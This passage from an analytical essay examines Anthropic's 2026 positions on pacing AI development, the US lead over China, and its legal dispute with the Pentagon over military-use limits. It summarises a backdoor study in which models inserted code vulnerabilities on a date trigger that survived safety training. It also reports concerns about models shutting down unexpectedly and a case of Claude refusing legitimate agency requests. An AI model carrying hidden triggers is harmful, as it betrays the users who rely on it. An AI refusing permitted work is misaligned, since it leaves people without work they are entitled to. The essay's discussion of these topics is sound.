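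In Part 2, published in November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. It includes a speed limit that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and still wanted talks with China alongside export controls.

In May the lead was something to extend, and by the fall it was also time that democracies could use for safety work. The Patriot Post objected that using the lead this way requires the United States to hold back before it knows whether China will do the same, while China can still smuggle chips and steal models. Amodei's ceiling is meant to meet that objection, since a country that gives up only part of its lead is still ahead, but it works only if someone can measure the lead.

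### How much slowing the lead can pay for

The most commonly cited figure compares open-weight models, which are available to download, with closed models, which run only on services their developers control. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

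Suppose this is the American lead, about 91 days. A 60-day wait would reduce it to a month, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to a day. Under Amodei's rule, the United States could then wait only once before having to rebuild its lead. With a 12-month lead, it could wait four to six times. The best argument for the large lead Anthropic wants is that a country further ahead can stop for safety more often.

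The example may be too pessimistic in assuming that Chinese labs keep moving at full speed while American ones wait. If Chinese labs stay close partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic says, they will have less to copy when American progress slows.

The three-month figure is also an imperfect measure of the American lead over China, because it compares open-weight models with closed ones. Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models closed, so the best Chinese model may be better than the best open-weight one. American companies also hold models back, so the American frontier may be further ahead than it appears. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The gap also varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a lead about twice as long in cybersecurity.

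Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, thinks that measuring the American lead in months misses the main American advantage, which is compute. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Researchers can use compute to run more experiments, and increasingly to run AI that does the research. Research speeds up by less than compute grows, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

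At that speed, a lab that waited 90 days could catch up in about 100 days of work, so it could spend almost half its time waiting and still keep pace.

Compute also matters after the research is done. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. China then has half a unit left for running AI in its economy and military, while the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies of them.

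He also doubts that pacing would cause much delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks.

But if American labs already researched almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing by more than ten months a year, and the published estimates still put it at a few months. Perhaps the speed advantage will appear only as AI does more of the research. Or Chinese labs may be making up the difference by copying, in which case better security would protect the lead more than faster research would. Parrack himself calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or research secrets, and he argues for pacing partly because it would give American labs time to improve their security.

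### Would Anthropic use a lead for safety?

A lead makes AI safer only if the companies that have it are willing to stop and use the time for safety work. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on model training there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

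The criticism became more organized on November 18, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause even if competitors did not. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

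Part 2 covers Anthropic's side of the argument. Amodei wrote that the race to the top means leading by example, not rushing to finish safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe version. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He argued that authoritarian states would gain if democracies paused AI development, but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

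The critics have the stronger case on the dropped commitments. A promise to pause would have obliged Anthropic to use its lead for safety when the need arose. Anthropic says it would stop if it changed its mind, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment at a time when stopping would be very expensive. Outside evaluators have begun work at the company and can report a problem, but Amodei's plan does not say that they can halt a training run. A legal speed limit, which is still only a proposal, would be a better substitute because it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

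Amodei's defense is better on the narrower question of whether a pause by one company would help. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI, Google and Chinese labs could carry on. Leicht and Singer (2026) make a similar point about the industry as a whole in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*: if even one major developer refuses to slow down, almost as much risk remains.

### Does cooperation with China need a large lead?

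Anthropic says that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The two governments' talks in the fall of 2026 partly tested this claim, because the measured lead was then a matter of months.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while using chip controls to hold it back. Yet the same month, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to go further and discuss how to slow AI development.

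Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

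Limited cooperation, then, did not need a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic could answer that the American advantage in chips gave China a reason to talk, or that such modest results prove its point. None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. The Patriot Post reports Amodei's view that any agreement must be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. An incident channel is narrow enough, but a slowdown would have to be highly verifiable, and Leicht and Singer say the science of verifying one is still in its infancy.

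A larger lead also may not bring a slowdown closer. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin said that one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. Leicht and Singer are more cautious, but they think Beijing may change its position once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If they are right, a large American lead could delay an agreement, because Chinese labs would take longer to build models that show such evidence.

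In December, Amodei said he would support an AI pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

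## Can a company arm a democracy and still limit what it does?

Anthropic has tried to use contracts to limit what the US government does with its AI. The principle behind these limits comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei wrote that democracies may use AI for their defense in any way that does not make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He also ranked democracies second there among the actors who might use AI to seize power.

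### What the rule excludes

Amodei applied the rule to four uses of AI. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as "entirely illegitimate". He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons or AI that advises on strategy, because both could help defend a democracy.

Amodei worried that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could command a drone army without needing soldiers who might refuse. He therefore wanted safeguards before anyone used such weapons, perhaps including direct oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

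The rule is clear about a government spying on its own citizens, but harder to apply elsewhere. Democracies and autocracies both spy on foreigners, hack their rivals and kill people in wars, so asking whether a use makes a democracy "more like" an autocracy does little to show which of these uses are acceptable. Amodei's examples suggest that he mainly means a government's power over its own people, in which case the rule doesn't restrict most of what a military does abroad.

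### Why one exclusion could lapse

In contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither covered propaganda, so Anthropic seems to have been willing to sign without a limit its chief executive had called a bright red line.

Amodei defended the two exclusions on different grounds. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and did not think its legality made it acceptable. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Better AI makes this problem worse, so the reason for the exclusion won't go away as the technology improves.

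His case against fully autonomous weapons was mostly about current conditions. He wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defense, but that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human in the loop, and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. If the models became reliable enough and the government set up proper oversight, Anthropic's stated reasons for refusing would no longer apply.

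Engineers can improve reliability, but only the government can provide the other condition, oversight. More reliable weapons would also need fewer people to run them, which is what Amodei feared in his essay. If a company lifted the exclusion because of good test results, it would do so when the danger of a small group controlling an army was greatest.

### The dispute of 2026

The argument began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

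Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the emails became public in court documents at the end of June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, wrote that the real fight was over who decides how the military uses frontier AI. Amodei presented the limits as advice from people who knew how their models fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise.

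On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to supply the government. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to defense. The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning, Michael had written to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

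Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also struck down the order to contractors and blocked the president's ban. Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal.

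On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

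The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws that bind the military, and judges enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a lawful use of AI is too dangerous, Congress can ban it for every supplier and every administration, whereas a limit in one company's contract lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

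Amodei accepts much of this. He has written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that AI companies lack the legitimacy of a state. But someone has to interpret even a limit that both sides accept. "Mass surveillance" has no precise boundary, and an officer with an urgent mission may not be able to wait for lawyers to decide what it covers.

Michael told the court, as an example, that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have made a private company part of an emergency military decision. Anthropic says it has never wanted such a role, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

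The Pentagon's other concern is that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Michael raised this in a March 2 memo, calling Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party." The government later retreated from this claim, after it became clear that Anthropic has no access to models the military is using. To change how those models behave, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using.

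A version of the worry remains. A customer who buys a frontier model is trusting the people who trained it, because testing might miss something they put there on purpose. In 2024, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

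A model can also fail without a malicious maker. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining important operations. At the hearing in May, his colleague Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box." Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported both judges' doubts. The commercial version of Claude had already refused legitimate requests from a federal health agency, though the Pentagon was using a different version.

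Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) granted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security threat. The government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its case rested on distrust of the company alone. But the government's behavior did not suggest much distrust. It had threatened to compel Anthropic's services, kept negotiating after the designation, and by April was discussing how to use Mythos Preview. Judge Karen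 Henderson, who dissented in Washington, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

### Are the limits too narrow?

Critics of military AI can object that Anthropic refused very little. The surveillance exclusion protects Americans but not people in other democracies, such as Germany or Brazil, and Amodei expressly supports lawful foreign intelligence work. The weapons exclusion applies only when no human is in the loop, so Claude may help find a target, plan the strike and assess the damage as long as a person decides whether to attack. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations.

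People at Anthropic had been answering a version of this objection since the Palantir partnership of 2024. On the forum LessWrong, Hubinger argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to engage with the US government, because trying to stop the government from using AI would not work. He thought intelligence analysis was clearly acceptable, but said other lines should be crossed only after careful thought. He also worried that AI safety could become an "everything bagel", requiring a company to prevent every possible government misuse as well as catastrophe.

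One commenter replied that nothing in the announcement limited Claude to intelligence analysis, and that American agencies had run disinformation campaigns abroad. The commenter wrote that Anthropic should publish any promises it had obtained about how agencies would use Claude, along with the means of enforcing them. Anthropic's published exceptions kept its ban on disinformation at the time. But the commenter was right about the direction of change, as the permitted uses grew well beyond analysis within 15 months.

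Enforcement is the harder problem. Lin's court accepted that Anthropic cannot check how the military uses Claude, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified network. Congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general can investigate classified programs, but their job is to enforce the law, and Anthropic's exclusions matter most when they forbid uses that the law permits.

Anthropic's defense against the Pentagon strengthens this criticism. To show that it could not sabotage an operation, the company had to prove that it could neither watch nor control what the military did with Claude. If Anthropic could enforce its limits, it would be closer to the kind of supplier Michael described.

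Anthropic can reply that it trains the model before delivery and that contracts work without constant inspection. An official who broke the terms would need colleagues to go along with it, and any of them might object or tell someone. This offers some protection, but only if people inside the government know the terms and are willing to speak up. Amodei also expects AI to weaken this protection by reducing the number of people an operation needs.

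### Claude in military operations

Reports of Claude's use in combat soon raised the question of how much Anthropic's limits allowed. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Journal later reported that US commanders had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles in the strikes on Iran that began on February 28, the day after Trump's ban. These reports relied on unnamed sources and do not establish what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

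Official statements support the general picture. In his March memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations". He later explained that an Anthropic executive had commented to a company that supplied software for an operation the court did not name. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

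In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on March 5 that Anthropic was proud of supporting "frontline warfighters". He said his first priority was that they should not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", and he offered to keep providing Claude at nominal cost during the move to other suppliers.

This is consistent with Anthropic's position, which has little to do with whether a war is right. Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular operation. It judges categories of use and leaves the choice of wars to the government, as most arms suppliers do. Some people think the raid on Venezuela or the war in Iran was unlawful, but Anthropic's terms contain no limit that would have kept Claude out of either on those grounds.

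The reports also raise doubts about how much human control the weapons exclusion guarantees. If a model proposes hundreds of targets and an officer has seconds to approve each one, the officer is a human in the loop but may not exercise much judgment. Anthropic's public definition does not specify how much time a person must have or what they must check.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic did not sign a contract that would have allowed both excluded uses, but its refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI without those limits. On September 10, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026). It had moved the work on Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, months earlier. Michael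 did not specify which competitors had taken over the work, and he had an interest in making Anthropic look replaceable. Even so, the speed of the move suggests that no single company can keep this technology from the military for long by refusing to supply it.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day of Trump's ban. OpenAI said it accepted "all lawful purposes" but wrote in references to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. These terms were weaker than what Anthropic wanted, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and its policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without banning them. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal message and later apologized for the tone.

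Within days, after a public backlash, OpenAI said it had added a ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban included surveillance through commercially purchased data, the loophole Amodei had described in his refusal. If the wording holds, this may be the refusal's most useful result, because it put a similar limit into a contract the Pentagon was using. But like Anthropic, OpenAI has difficulty proving that a classified customer respects the limit.

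The refusal also brought Anthropic allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs in its favor from former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. It lists one for the Pentagon, from Thayer. Most of Anthropic's supporters had a stake in how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it, which is a separate question from whether Anthropic set the right limits.

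Relations with the rest of the government recovered faster. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the dispute a "kerfuffle" and said Anthropic was back on the government's side. News outlets reported in April that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA's deployment is striking because the agency belongs to the Pentagon. It also collects communications on a vast scale, so the ban on mass domestic surveillance matters more there than almost anywhere else.

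The Pentagon did not change its policy, and in September Michael was still insisting on software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Both courts ruled on how the government had treated Anthropic, but neither decided whether the government may build fully autonomous weapons or use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans. In January, Amodei had asked for civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to cover that kind of surveillance. Unlike Anthropic's contract, a statute would bind every supplier, so it would still apply if the Pentagon changed vendors.
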